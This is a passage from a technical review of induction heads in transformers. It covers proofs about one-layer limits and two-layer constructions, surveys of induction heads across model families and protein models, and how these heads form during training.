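which means that the product of the three must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

The proof uses a puzzle about communication. Alice has a list of *k* bits and Bob has a number *i*. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the *i*-th bit. Alice doesn't know *i*, so her message must let Bob recover any bit, and it has to be at least *k* bits long.

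Sanford and colleagues turn this into an induction problem by placing a symbol of Bob's before each of Alice's bits. Bob's symbol is "?" before the bit that Bob wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

with Alice's bits in bold. The induction rule gives the token after the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

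Now suppose a one-layer transformer can solve this. Each position's contribution to the final attention step depends only on its token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore add up the contributions from her positions without knowing Bob's number. For each head, she sends Bob a total weight and a weighted average of *m* numbers, which takes a constant times *hmp* bits altogether. Bob adds the contributions from the other positions and computes the transformer's answer. The message must be at least *k* bits long, where *k* = (*n* − 1)/2, which gives the bound.

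The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can write Bob's symbol into the position of the bit that follows it, so Alice can no longer compute any of the second layer's contributions alone. Sanford and colleagues note that a two-layer solution needs only a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and bits of precision that grow with log *n*. If the sequence doubles in length, the minimum size of a one-layer model doubles, while a two-layer model needs only a constant number of extra bits.

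The theorem holds for one-layer models with any position encoding and any function for decoding the output, so even a very powerful MLP after the attention layer would not help. But it applies only to models that must answer correctly on every possible sequence, and it only sets a minimum size. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, a stream 768 dimensions wide and a context of 8,192 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, *hmp* is about 147,000, while the minimum set by the theorem is a few thousand at most. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why induction heads never formed in their one-layer model. Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, likewise consider the bound negligible for models with a billion parameters or more.

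Experiments suggest that the practical obstacle is training. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) generated random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which every repeated token had the same successor as before. A standard one-layer model with a hidden size of 1,024 had difficulty learning the rule, while a two-layer model learned it perfectly. Adding two more layers did not speed up learning further. One layer may have enough room for some sprawling solution, but training does not seem to find it, and the compact solution needs a second layer.

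One-layer transformers are similarly limited at plain copying. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that no one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on the distance between tokens can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. The distance from each output symbol back to its original depends on the string's length, and a single layer cannot adjust for that. Two layers can adjust for it using rotary position encoding, a standard method that makes attention sensitive to distance.

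### What two layers can do

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs can implement the basic induction rule. In the proof, the first head needs only relative position because it always attends to the previous token, whatever the tokens are, while the second needs only content because it attends to a matching token wherever it appears.

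Matching on longer contexts is harder. In a Markov chain of order *k*, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last *k* symbols. To predict such a chain from the context alone, a model can find every place where the same *k* symbols occurred in the same order and count what came next:

$$\hat{\pi}_k(s) = \frac{\text{number of times } s \text{ followed the last } k \text{ symbols}}{\text{number of times the last } k \text{ symbols occurred earlier}}$$

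With *k* = 1, this is the induction rule with counts. If A was followed by B three times and by C once, the rule gives B a probability of three quarters.

Earlier constructions for any *k* needed either three layers or a number of heads that grew with *k*. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough. The first head attends to the previous *k* positions with weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on, and these unequal weights preserve the order of the symbols. For *k* = 2, the position after "X A" receives a vector that is ¾ X and ¼ A. At each position, an MLP then builds the corresponding vector for the current symbol and the one before it. The second head compares the two kinds of vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. If the text has just reached "X A" again, an earlier "X A" scores 1, "A X" scores 0.6 and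 "Y A" scores 0.1. If attention is sharp enough, the second head attends only to positions that follow an exact match.

The construction needs an MLP, layer normalisation (which rescales vectors to a standard size) and relative position encodings. The embedding dimension is 6*S* + 3 for an alphabet of *S* symbols, and the precision must grow with *k* and the logarithm of the sequence length. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. The paper's separate proof about training on Markov chains covers only *k* = 1, in a simplified model with most components already set to values that work well.

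### Giving each key its predecessor

If one-layer models fail because their keys lack information about the preceding token, supplying it directly should help. Olsson and colleagues tested this by modifying the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head *h* has one extra trainable number, α, which mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k^h_{j-1}$$

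The function σ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. When the proportion is near 1, the head works as usual. When it is near 0, the key at each position comes almost entirely from the previous token, so the key carries information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide.

One-layer models ordinarily gain relatively little from a longer context. With smeared keys, they developed the marked improvement in token-loss difference that otherwise requires a second layer. Two-layer models with smeared keys showed this improvement earlier in training than those without. Both results would be expected if making the preceding token available is the slow or missing step. However, smeared keys let every head respond to pairs of adjacent tokens, which may help with more than induction. Olsson and colleagues ran this experiment only on one- and two-layer models, and they consider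 it weak evidence about large models.

Xu and colleagues extended the idea to values, so a head can mix each key and each value with its predecessor in separate proportions. To follow the induction rule, the head takes its keys from the previous token and its values from the current one. They proved that one such layer can carry out a formal version of the rule exactly, with half the width of a standard two-layer construction. The standard circuit needs the extra width because it has to store both the current token and its predecessor at every position. In their experiment with 8,000 tokens, a single modified layer learned the rule perfectly and much faster than two standard layers.

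It also matters whether the keys or the queries receive information about the preceding token. Maitra and colleagues trained very small one-layer models in which the keys, the queries or both took in some of this information. Accuracy on an induction task was 0.949 with the change to the keys alone, 0.811 with the change to both, and below chance with the change to the queries alone. The standard account predicts this last result, because knowing what came before the *current* A does not help a head find the token that came after an *earlier* one. But when the researchers randomly varied the distance between the two occurrences, models without any change did best.

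These experiments suggest that the circuit needs access to a token's predecessor, but not that it needs a previous-token head, since a small change to the keys can replace that head. Even the need for the predecessor depends on the architecture. Unlike the models of Olsson and colleagues, GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, so a head there can instead find the earlier A and attend to the position after it. Mamba can combine neighbouring tokens through a short convolution.

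Models can also work with fewer induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds a built-in component that copies directly from the context. With this component, the rest of the model formed only 4 induction heads instead of the usual 13 to 15, and the model was better at copying random sequences.

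## How widely induction heads recur in transformers

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers. All were decoder-only, the usual design for text generators, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half of them without MLPs. Another set had the same designs but were trained only on internet books. Six larger models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The rest had smeared keys. Every standard model with more than one layer formed induction heads, and no standard one-layer model did.

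The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of model size, but the 34 models are not independent trials. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and models with the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Induction heads also formed in the series trained on books, which is the only check on whether the pattern depends on the particular training text.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam applied the same behavioural definition to other organisations' models and reported potential induction heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. The test text was the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, given twice. In one head of the largest GPT-2, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. Researchers have since found heads that pass some version of the test in EleutherAI's Pythia,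 the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and Alibaba's Qwen. Including Anthropic's original models, such heads have appeared in models from at least five organisations.

### How many induction heads a model has

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) compared several of these families with a single test. Each sequence had 256 tokens: random filler, a pair A B, more filler, and then A again. Xu divided each head's attention to B by its attention to a typical other position, and counted the head as an induction head if the ratio was at least 50. A head can reach this ratio with less than a fifth of its attention on B.

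| Model | Attention heads | Induction heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M parameters | 144 | 3–6 | 2–4% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 2% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 2% |

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 1 billion for each token. The experts replace the MLPs, so the attention heads work as they do in a standard transformer.

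Xu concludes that the number of induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads. The table is weak evidence for this. Pythia 410M has three times as many heads as Pythia 1B and nearly four times as many induction heads, so the share hardly changes within that family. OLMo and OLMoE have lower shares, but they also differ from Pythia in design and training data.

The number of induction heads counted depends more on the threshold than on any of these differences. Pythia 1B has 3 induction heads at a threshold ratio of 50, 6 at 30 and 11 at 10. Xu also measured how much attention heads pay to randomly chosen positions and used the 99th percentile as a noise floor. In Pythia 1B, 33 heads, or about 26%, are above that floor. In OLMo 1B, two heads have ratios above 100, and removing those two does nearly as much damage as removing a larger set. Some models therefore have a few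 heads that clearly specialize in induction, while others have no sharp boundary between induction heads and heads with several functions.

These models were also poor at the task. The three with about a billion active parameters answered correctly only 1% to 5% of the time before Xu removed the induction heads, so the drop to almost zero was small in absolute terms.

Pythia 160M's measured induction ability can depend heavily on the test. In Xu's test, which used random sequences with a single repeated token, the model was right 4.7% of the time, and removing two heads reduced this to 0.05%. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) used the same kind of sequence and reports a loss 7.7 nats worse than random guessing, with no measurable induction circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a run of five tokens instead of one, and the model then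 copied the next token correctly at least 92.9% of the time.

The amount of repetition probably explains much of the gap, since trained induction heads match on more than one token when they can. Venkatesh's sequences were also much shorter, at 21 tokens against Xu's 256. Venkatesh's result is the only reported absence in these surveys of models with two or more layers, and it seems the test failed to bring out the behaviour.

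Venkatesh also measured circuit size by removing heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance. This took 22 heads in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B, but only two to six in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Venkatesh attributes the smaller counts to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values (seven heads per set in the largest of these models). If one removal disables a shared set, counting removals understates how many heads are involved. Venkatesh concedes that the two families also differ in their data and training, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

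*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* found no distinct class of induction heads. It reports average induction scores of around 0.5 in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with most heads in a model scoring about the same. These scores are probably on a different scale from attention weights, since otherwise the average head would put half its attention on the token after the match, which is hard to reconcile with the other surveys. Whatever the scale, a score that most heads share cannot show that a model has a few specialised ones.

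### Where in the network they sit

Induction heads form at different depths in different models. Olsson and colleagues found that they formed in the last layer of small attention-only models, but were more often in the second-to-last layer of five- and six-layer models with MLPs. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half of the network.

Lieberum found induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. In Xu's survey, which counts layers from zero, Pythia 1B had one induction head in layer 4 and two in layer 7, while OLMo 1B had one each in layers 2, 4 and 12.

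These surveys found no induction heads in the first layer. The standard circuit predicts this, since an induction head needs the output of an earlier layer. Induction heads seem able to form in almost any later layer, and larger models have many more layers where they could form.

### Whether the wiring recurs as well

All of these counts rely on behavioural tests, which a head can pass with a non-standard circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, where an induction head can find its target using position information instead of a previous-token head. Lieberum's finding in GPT-2 is good evidence that the behaviour recurs, but it doesn't show which circuit produces it.

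Evidence about the weights themselves is much scarcer, and most of it comes from very small models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for somewhat larger models. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and asked whether a model copies rare and common words with the same circuit. Each sequence had five tokens followed by a target, ten distractors and the same five tokens again, and the model had to produce the target. In four conditions, all the tokens in a sequence came from a single frequency band. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to how often each token occurs in the training data.

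The researchers extracted each circuit with an automated method that tries cutting each connection between components. It cuts a connection by replacing its signal with the signal from a sequence where the repetition has been destroyed. If the model's output barely changes, the connection stays cut. They did this three times for each model and condition, with fresh tokens each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

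The circuits differed across the five word-frequency conditions, but the differences had little effect on accuracy. Adding connections found only with rare words improved performance on common words nearly as much as on rare ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three conditions were enough for almost all of the full circuit's accuracy. The heads that attend to the right answer were concentrated among those shared by all five circuits. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 of the heads that attend to the right answer were shared.

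Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the wiring using the weights alone. The heads with the induction pattern had significantly stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did (*p* ≤ 0.0083 throughout). The standard circuit requires this composition, and the result holds in models with MLPs. However, the test compared groups of heads, so some individual heads may be wired differently. All five models also belong to one family.

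The same experiment shows why circuits from different models are hard to compare directly. When two circuits were extracted from Pythia 1.4B with words of the same frequency, the connections they shared made up only 38% of all the connections in either, compared with 37% for words of different frequencies. Since circuits from one model overlap this little, a mismatch between two models' lists of connections is almost no evidence that their mechanisms differ, so researchers have to compare what the components do.

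Xu's survey allows a rough comparison of where previous-token heads and induction heads sit in four models. In the 124M model, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, one head attends to the previous token far more selectively than any other, with ratios between about 24,000 and 82,000. In all three, this head is in an earlier layer than the induction heads Xu names, so it could supply their keys. In OLMo 1B, the most selective previous-token head is in layer 11, too late to supply keys to the induction heads in layers 2 and 4, but weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1 could do so.

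Xu also removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and accuracy on the induction test fell to between 0% and 0.3%. This is consistent with the standard wiring, but removing that many heads could damage the model in other ways. Xu lists identical control results for this removal and for the removal of the induction heads, which suggests that the control was not repeated for the layers that contain previous-token heads.

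For models with 7 billion parameters or more, the evidence comes from a more complicated task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, followed by a new sum to complete in the same way. The researchers replaced the signals on particular paths through the network to see which carried the pattern. In Mistral-7B they found three previous-token heads in layer 29 and seven induction-like heads in layers 30 and 31. Llama-3 8B had a similar arrangement. The previous-token heads come before the induction-like heads, as in the standard circuit, but the induction-like heads pass on "add one" instead of copying a token, so they are at most a related kind of head.

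### Beyond English text

A model's main language should hardly affect a test on random tokens, but its training text could affect whether induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that matched prefixes on random tokens and also helped translate between English, French and German. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from "concept" induction heads that copy a word's meaning, and finds that the concept heads' output does not depend on the language. These results show that the heads in one model can serve several languages, but not that models trained separately on each language would all form them.

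Evidence from code is similarly indirect. About 10% of the main training data that Olsson and colleagues used was Python, but they trained no model on code alone.

Proteins are a more demanding case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that often contains the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examines two protein sequence models, ESM-3 with 1.4 billion parameters and ESM-C with 600 million. Both are encoders, so each position can attend in both directions, and they learn by filling in hidden amino acids instead of predicting the next one.

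The researchers hid one amino acid in a repeated segment and asked the two models to restore it. Both models were right at least 99% of the time when the two copies of the segment were identical, whether in random sequences or in natural proteins. They were right about 79% of the time when the copies had mutated.

In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 attention heads consistently belonged to the circuit for mutated repeats. Pomerants and colleagues grouped them by behaviour:

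- 99 heads attended to positions at a fixed distance, forwards or backwards.
- 43 heads favoured particular amino acids.
- The remaining 7 were induction heads, mostly in the middle and later layers.

These induction heads attend to the *corresponding* position in the other copy, not the one after it. An encoder needs to attend this way because it fills in hidden amino acids. If the hidden one is fourth in its segment, the answer is the fourth in the other copy, and the model has to find it from the neighbours on both sides. Heads in early layers that attend at fixed distances supply information about those neighbours, much as a previous-token head does in a text model.

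Whether the heads in the protein models count as induction heads depends on the definition. A perfect head of this kind would score zero on the usual prefix-matching score, which measures attention to the token *after* the match. If an induction head is any head that finds a matching context and copies the corresponding token, the protein models have induction heads, even though their training data and training goal differ from those of language models. This is the most informative case outside text, although both models come from the same series.

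Two studies of speech models give weaker evidence that induction heads recur. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) scored prefix matching separately on speech and text tokens, and found a similar distribution of scores for random and well-formed inputs. It then selected the highest-scoring heads, a method that returns some heads even if none are induction heads. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) used the same selection method, with random text tokens, on a speech recogniser built on a language model, so any induction heads in it may have come from the language model.

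None of these surveys covers models of DNA, music or images, or text encoders such as BERT, so the surveys provide no evidence on whether induction heads recur in those models.

### How independent the observations are

Chance does not plausibly explain why induction heads recur, because heads in a network with random weights spread their attention almost evenly and so score close to zero. It is much less clear how many separate observations the census contains.

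The text models share a basic design, a training goal and much of their data, so finding induction heads in another one is only weak evidence that the need to copy explains the heads. Studies also often use the same models. Xu, Venkatesh, and Bayat Makou and colleagues all use Pythia, and OLMo and OLMoE share a data source and a style of architecture.

The simplest check for recurrence is to repeat a training run from new random weights. Xu did this six times with a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, some of which stated a code word and later asked for it. The model learned to recall the word in all six runs, but Xu's method picked out a different set of heads in each. In one run, the four crucial heads were all in the first layer. A first-layer head cannot tell what came before another token, so those four were not following the induction rule. They may have learned to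 recognise the code words, which came from a fixed list of 512. The experiment shows that separate runs can solve a retrieval task in different ways, but it does not test whether induction heads recur.

Most of the studies also have a weakness in measurement, because they identify heads only by where they attend. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that strengthen induction heads in small Pythia models. A score based on attention alone was worse at finding these examples than one that included what the head writes. A count based on attention could therefore include heads that find the match without copying it.

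A stricter test would use several random initialisations for each combination of architecture and data, including datasets with no text in common. The researchers would choose the test sequences and threshold before looking at any model, and would score copying as well as matching. They would vary the length of the repeated passage, so that a model such as Pythia 160M could not pass or fail only because of the length chosen. They would check whether each induction head gets its keys from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and count separately those that find the match by another route. They would also have to report every run in which no head passed.

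## How induction heads form during training

Induction heads tend to appear early in training, over a short period. Olsson and colleagues called this period the phase change, by analogy with melting ice, and made it central to their argument that the heads matter.

### The phase change

In their models, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1–2% of the way through for the large models. The token-loss difference jumped in the same window, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. This means the typical probability of the correct token was at most 16% higher at position 500 than at position 50 before the window, and about 50% higher afterwards. The loss difference then stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training and was about the same in small and large models. Olsson and colleagues found this surprising, because most abilities of language models improve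 gradually and with size.

The phase change is large enough to see in the overall training loss. The loss curve normally falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, but during the phase change it has a bump, the only place where the curve is not convex. A narrow skill such as arithmetic would barely affect the loss, because the loss is averaged over many tokens. In small models, the loss first departs from that of a one-layer model at this bump. A one-layer model has no induction heads, and its loss curve has no bump.

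Olsson and colleagues looked for an outside cause of the phase change. The window did not occur at the same time as any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and the small models trained on books went through the same change. But the other models were trained on the same text in the same order, which may partly explain why their windows coincide. The token-loss difference could stay at 0.4 nats while the mechanism behind it changed, so the evidence that induction heads cause most of the difference is stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

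### Why the loss falls suddenly

The usual explanation is that the parts of the circuit depend on each other. Copying helps most when the head attends to the right token, and the head can find that token only if an earlier head has recorded which token came before it. While all the parts are weak, strengthening any one barely improves the prediction, so the gradient for each part is small.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* illustrates this with a toy model in which three sets of numbers have to multiply to a target. In the simplest version, the parts are three single numbers and the target is 1:

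$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.1, the gradient pushes *a* up with a strength of about 0.01. If *b* and *c* have already reached 1, the push is 0.9, which is 90 times as strong. If all three instead start at 0.01 and follow the gradient continuously, they take 90 units of time to reach 0.1, and the loss only falls from 0.500 to 0.499. Within the next 10 units, they pass 0.9 and the loss drops below 0.04. The loss falls suddenly even though the three numbers grow smoothly, because it depends on their product.

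The researchers then looked for such parts in actual transformers. They trained two-layer models without MLPs to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then one of the characters again. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to take the answer from the context. It soon learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which was right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

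To find out which parts delayed the others, the researchers worked with a single head in the second layer. They supplied some parts in perfect form from the start of training and let the model learn the rest.

| Parts supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer does | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
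| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Smooth |

This points to three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the match between queries and keys, and the copying of the attended label. When the researchers increased the number of possible labels, copying took much longer to learn and the whole phase change came later, although earlier accounts had mostly treated copying as easy. When they increased the number of character classes instead, matching caused the delay. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason as a larger set of labels.

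All eight heads in the second layer of a full model became induction heads to some degree. The strongest could reach about 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven together could do the same without it. Removing any one of those seven had almost no effect, so ablating one head at a time would miss them. Each of the eight could also learn the task as the only head in its layer, but more slowly, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning even though the finished model does not need them.

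### The partial solutions that come first

The model has already learned something during the plateau. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model does during it, using sequences from Markov chains. Each chain had two or three symbols, and the next symbol depended only on the current one. Every sequence came from a new chain with randomly drawn transition probabilities, so memorising any one chain was useless and the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

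The best way to do this is to count pairs of neighbouring symbols, or bigrams. If the current symbol is *i*, the estimated probability that *j* comes next is

$$\hat{P}(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of times *j* has followed *i*, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times anything has followed *i*, and *k* is the number of symbols. The added 1 reflects the starting assumption that all transition probabilities are equally likely, and it matters less as the sequence grows.

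In the sequence A B A A B A B B A, A is followed by B three times and by A once, so the estimated probability that B comes next is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. A cruder method counts single symbols (unigrams) and ignores their order. It gives A the higher probability, because A occurs five times and B four times.

| Method | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.50 | 0.50 |
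| Single-symbol counts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Pair counts | 0.33 | 0.67 |

An induction head can count the pairs by spreading its attention equally over every token that followed an earlier A. Three quarters of its attention then goes to Bs. That share is close to the ideal estimate and gets closer as the sequence gets longer. Edelman and colleagues call such a head a statistical induction head.

The two-layer transformers used all three methods in turn. Their predictions began close to uniform, quickly came to resemble single-symbol counts, and stayed there for a long plateau. Then the loss fell a second time as the predictions switched to pair counts. By the end of training, the two layers had formed the standard induction circuit. A one-layer model never switched to pair counts.

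Learning the easy solution, counting single symbols, seems to delay models from learning the better one, counting pairs. Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where single-symbol counts carry no information. For example, if a chain is as likely to switch from A to B as from B to A, both symbols are equally common in the long run. Models trained on such chains learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. An explanation of the phase change that covers only the parts of the induction circuit leaves out this delay.

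Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model mathematically. The first step of training pushes the second layer towards matching identical symbols, but doesn't affect which position the first layer looks at. The first layer begins to favour looking back one position only in the second step. It also develops a weaker preference for looking back three, five or seven positions, although this doesn't help with the task. The real transformers briefly showed the same pattern just before their second drop in loss, which is a good sign that the simplified analysis captures something about how they learn.

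Muşat and colleagues obtained a more exact account for their task of looking up a label in a list of *N* labelled items. They proved that the three parts emerge in a fixed order:

1. Copying comes first, after a time proportional to *N*. An untrained attention layer averages over the whole context. That average contains a little of the correct label, so passing it on to the output immediately helps.
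2. Matching comes next. The untrained first layer also mixes a little of each item into the label that follows it, which gives the second layer a faint signal to match on. The signal is so weak that this stage takes a time proportional to *N*².
3. Attention to the previous token comes last, and quickly, because the other two parts are now in place and any improvement in the first layer directly improves the answer.

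Copying helps from the start, even without the other parts of the circuit. It makes matching worth learning, which in turn makes the previous-token head worth learning. The time to learn the whole circuit grows with *N*², so doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples that time.

The proof of this order assumes that all weights start at zero and that only these three quantities can change. In a less restricted version, 19 quantities could change, but only the same three grew large. Holding the other 16 at zero left the course of training almost the same, apart from speeding it up slightly.

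### Abrupt parts and competing circuits

The previous-token head may itself form abruptly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer that has to output the previous token at each position, which is this head's job without the rest of the induction circuit. They calculated the most probable attention pattern for a given amount of training data. With ordinary softmax attention, the layer attends evenly to everything until it has about 300 training sequences, then jumps to a pattern that favours the previous token. Physicists call this a first-order transition, in which two states are both stable and the favoured one changes at a threshold, as when water boils.

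The jump depends on softmax. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the layer soon learns to attend evenly and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. Lavie and colleagues saw both the jump and the gradual shift when they trained networks with Adam, a standard training algorithm. They varied the amount of data rather than the length of training, so their jump is not the phase change itself, but it suggests that transformers with linear attention should form the previous-token part less abruptly.

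Induction circuits also compete with other solutions. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the 2025 theory to data where some answers are memorisable, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a two-layer model, the memorised associations formed first. Once they are in place, the model already gets those cases right, and the cases stop contributing to the gradient for the induction circuit. The gradient that remains is a fraction

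$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. Here *f<sub>r</sub>* is the share of queries about rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and *f<sub>v</sub>* is the share of the other queries whose answer is not the usual partner. If both are 10%, the induction circuit gets only 19% of the gradient and forms much later.

Circuits in the same model can compete as well. In a model with three layers and one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three solve the task, and the random starting weights determine which one forms. Musat and colleagues varied two of these weights and mapped which circuit formed. In some parts of the map, a tiny change in the starting weights led to a different circuit.

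Which circuit formed depended on more than which one started strongest. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting value for a weight that belongs to the circuit in layers 2 and 3. The proposed explanation is that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 holds back the one in layers 1 and 3, which allows the one in layers 1 and 2 to form. This would help explain why the same ability appears in different heads in separate training runs. The theory applies to simplified models without MLPs, and the proof covers only training that starts from weights with a particular structure. In experiments, ordinary starting weights moved towards that structure.

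### Predicting when they form

Aoyama and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts when the heads form. During training a model reads a batch of *B* sequences, each *C* tokens long, and then updates its weights once. The number of updates before induction heads emerge is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

They defined emergence as the point where the best prefix-matching score in the model starts to climb. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the calculation is

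$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{2.79 \times 73.5} \approx 2{,}800$$

Each update covers 16 × 1,024 tokens, so the heads emerge after about 46 million tokens.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the configurations from two more random starts, and the timing hardly changed. How often word pairs repeated in the text affected how steeply the score rose, but not when it began to rise.

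By this formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Differences in batch size may therefore partly explain why reported windows for the phase change range from tens of millions of tokens to billions.

Pythia provides a rough check on the formula, although its models were among those Aoyama and colleagues used to fit it. With batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracks the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B using the attention ratio from the earlier survey. The ratio was 0.2 at 0.5 billion tokens, 3.9 at 1.1 billion and 172 at 6.3 billion, so the head seems to have started forming at about the predicted time.

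The formula appears to contradict the theory of Muşat and colleagues, in which longer contexts make induction heads form later. Aoyama and colleagues attribute a similar conflict with another study to longer contexts having different effects in different tasks. In ordinary text, a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, which both help induction heads form, but it also puts more distractors between a word and its earlier occurrence, which makes the match harder to find. In a task with one question per sequence, a longer context only adds distractors.

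Forming induction heads sooner does not always produce a better model. With training fixed at a billion tokens, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads form sooner and lowered the final loss, but raising it further increased the final loss.

### What happens after they form

The ability to follow the induction rule can outlast the heads that first provided it. Xu tested every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at a series of checkpoints and compared the first induction heads to appear with those at the end of training. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. OLMo kept its original induction head and gained others. In OLMoE, the attention ratios of the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

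Whether a head still matters after it stops doing induction depends on what it does next. In Pythia, the early induction heads that stopped doing induction became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Removing these heads when they first formed lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training had no harmful effect.

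One of the OLMoE heads instead began attending to the earlier copy of the current token, and removing it still lowered performance by 3.1 points. Xu explains this as the head taking on another role within the induction circuit. This is plausible, because Redwood had found heads of this kind feeding the induction heads' queries in a two-layer model. But these models do poorly on the induction test even when intact, and Xu had only one training run of each, so the evidence that heads turn over is stronger than the evidence for what any particular head becomes. Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads later become function-vector heads.

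Sometimes the in-context strategy disappears. In "The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers" (2023), Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained models on data that allowed two solutions, using the context or memorising the answers. The models first learned to use the context and later switched to memorised answers, while the training loss kept falling. A 2025 follow-up, "Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers", found that the final strategy was a hybrid that relied on both memorised labels and their presence in the context, and that it shared parts with the in-context strategy. In that setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the slow growth of the strategy that later replaced it.

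These models are small and were trained on artificial data, and in Olsson and colleagues' models the token-loss difference lasted until the end of training. Still, the result shows that training can remove a working in-context strategy.

Other tasks produce several abrupt changes. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, gave a two-layer model four items with labels and asked for the label of a fifth. There were three tasks, each with its own way of assigning labels, and the fifth item was not among the examples. The model therefore had to work out which task the examples came from. It learned this in three phases:

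- At 30–40% accuracy, it ignored the context and guessed from the item alone.
- At about 75%, it also attended to the labels in the context, but not to the items they belonged to. This helps by elimination. Suppose an item's label is "red" in one task and "blue" in another, and no two items in a sequence share a label. If "blue" appears among the examples, it belongs to a different item, so the answer must be "red".
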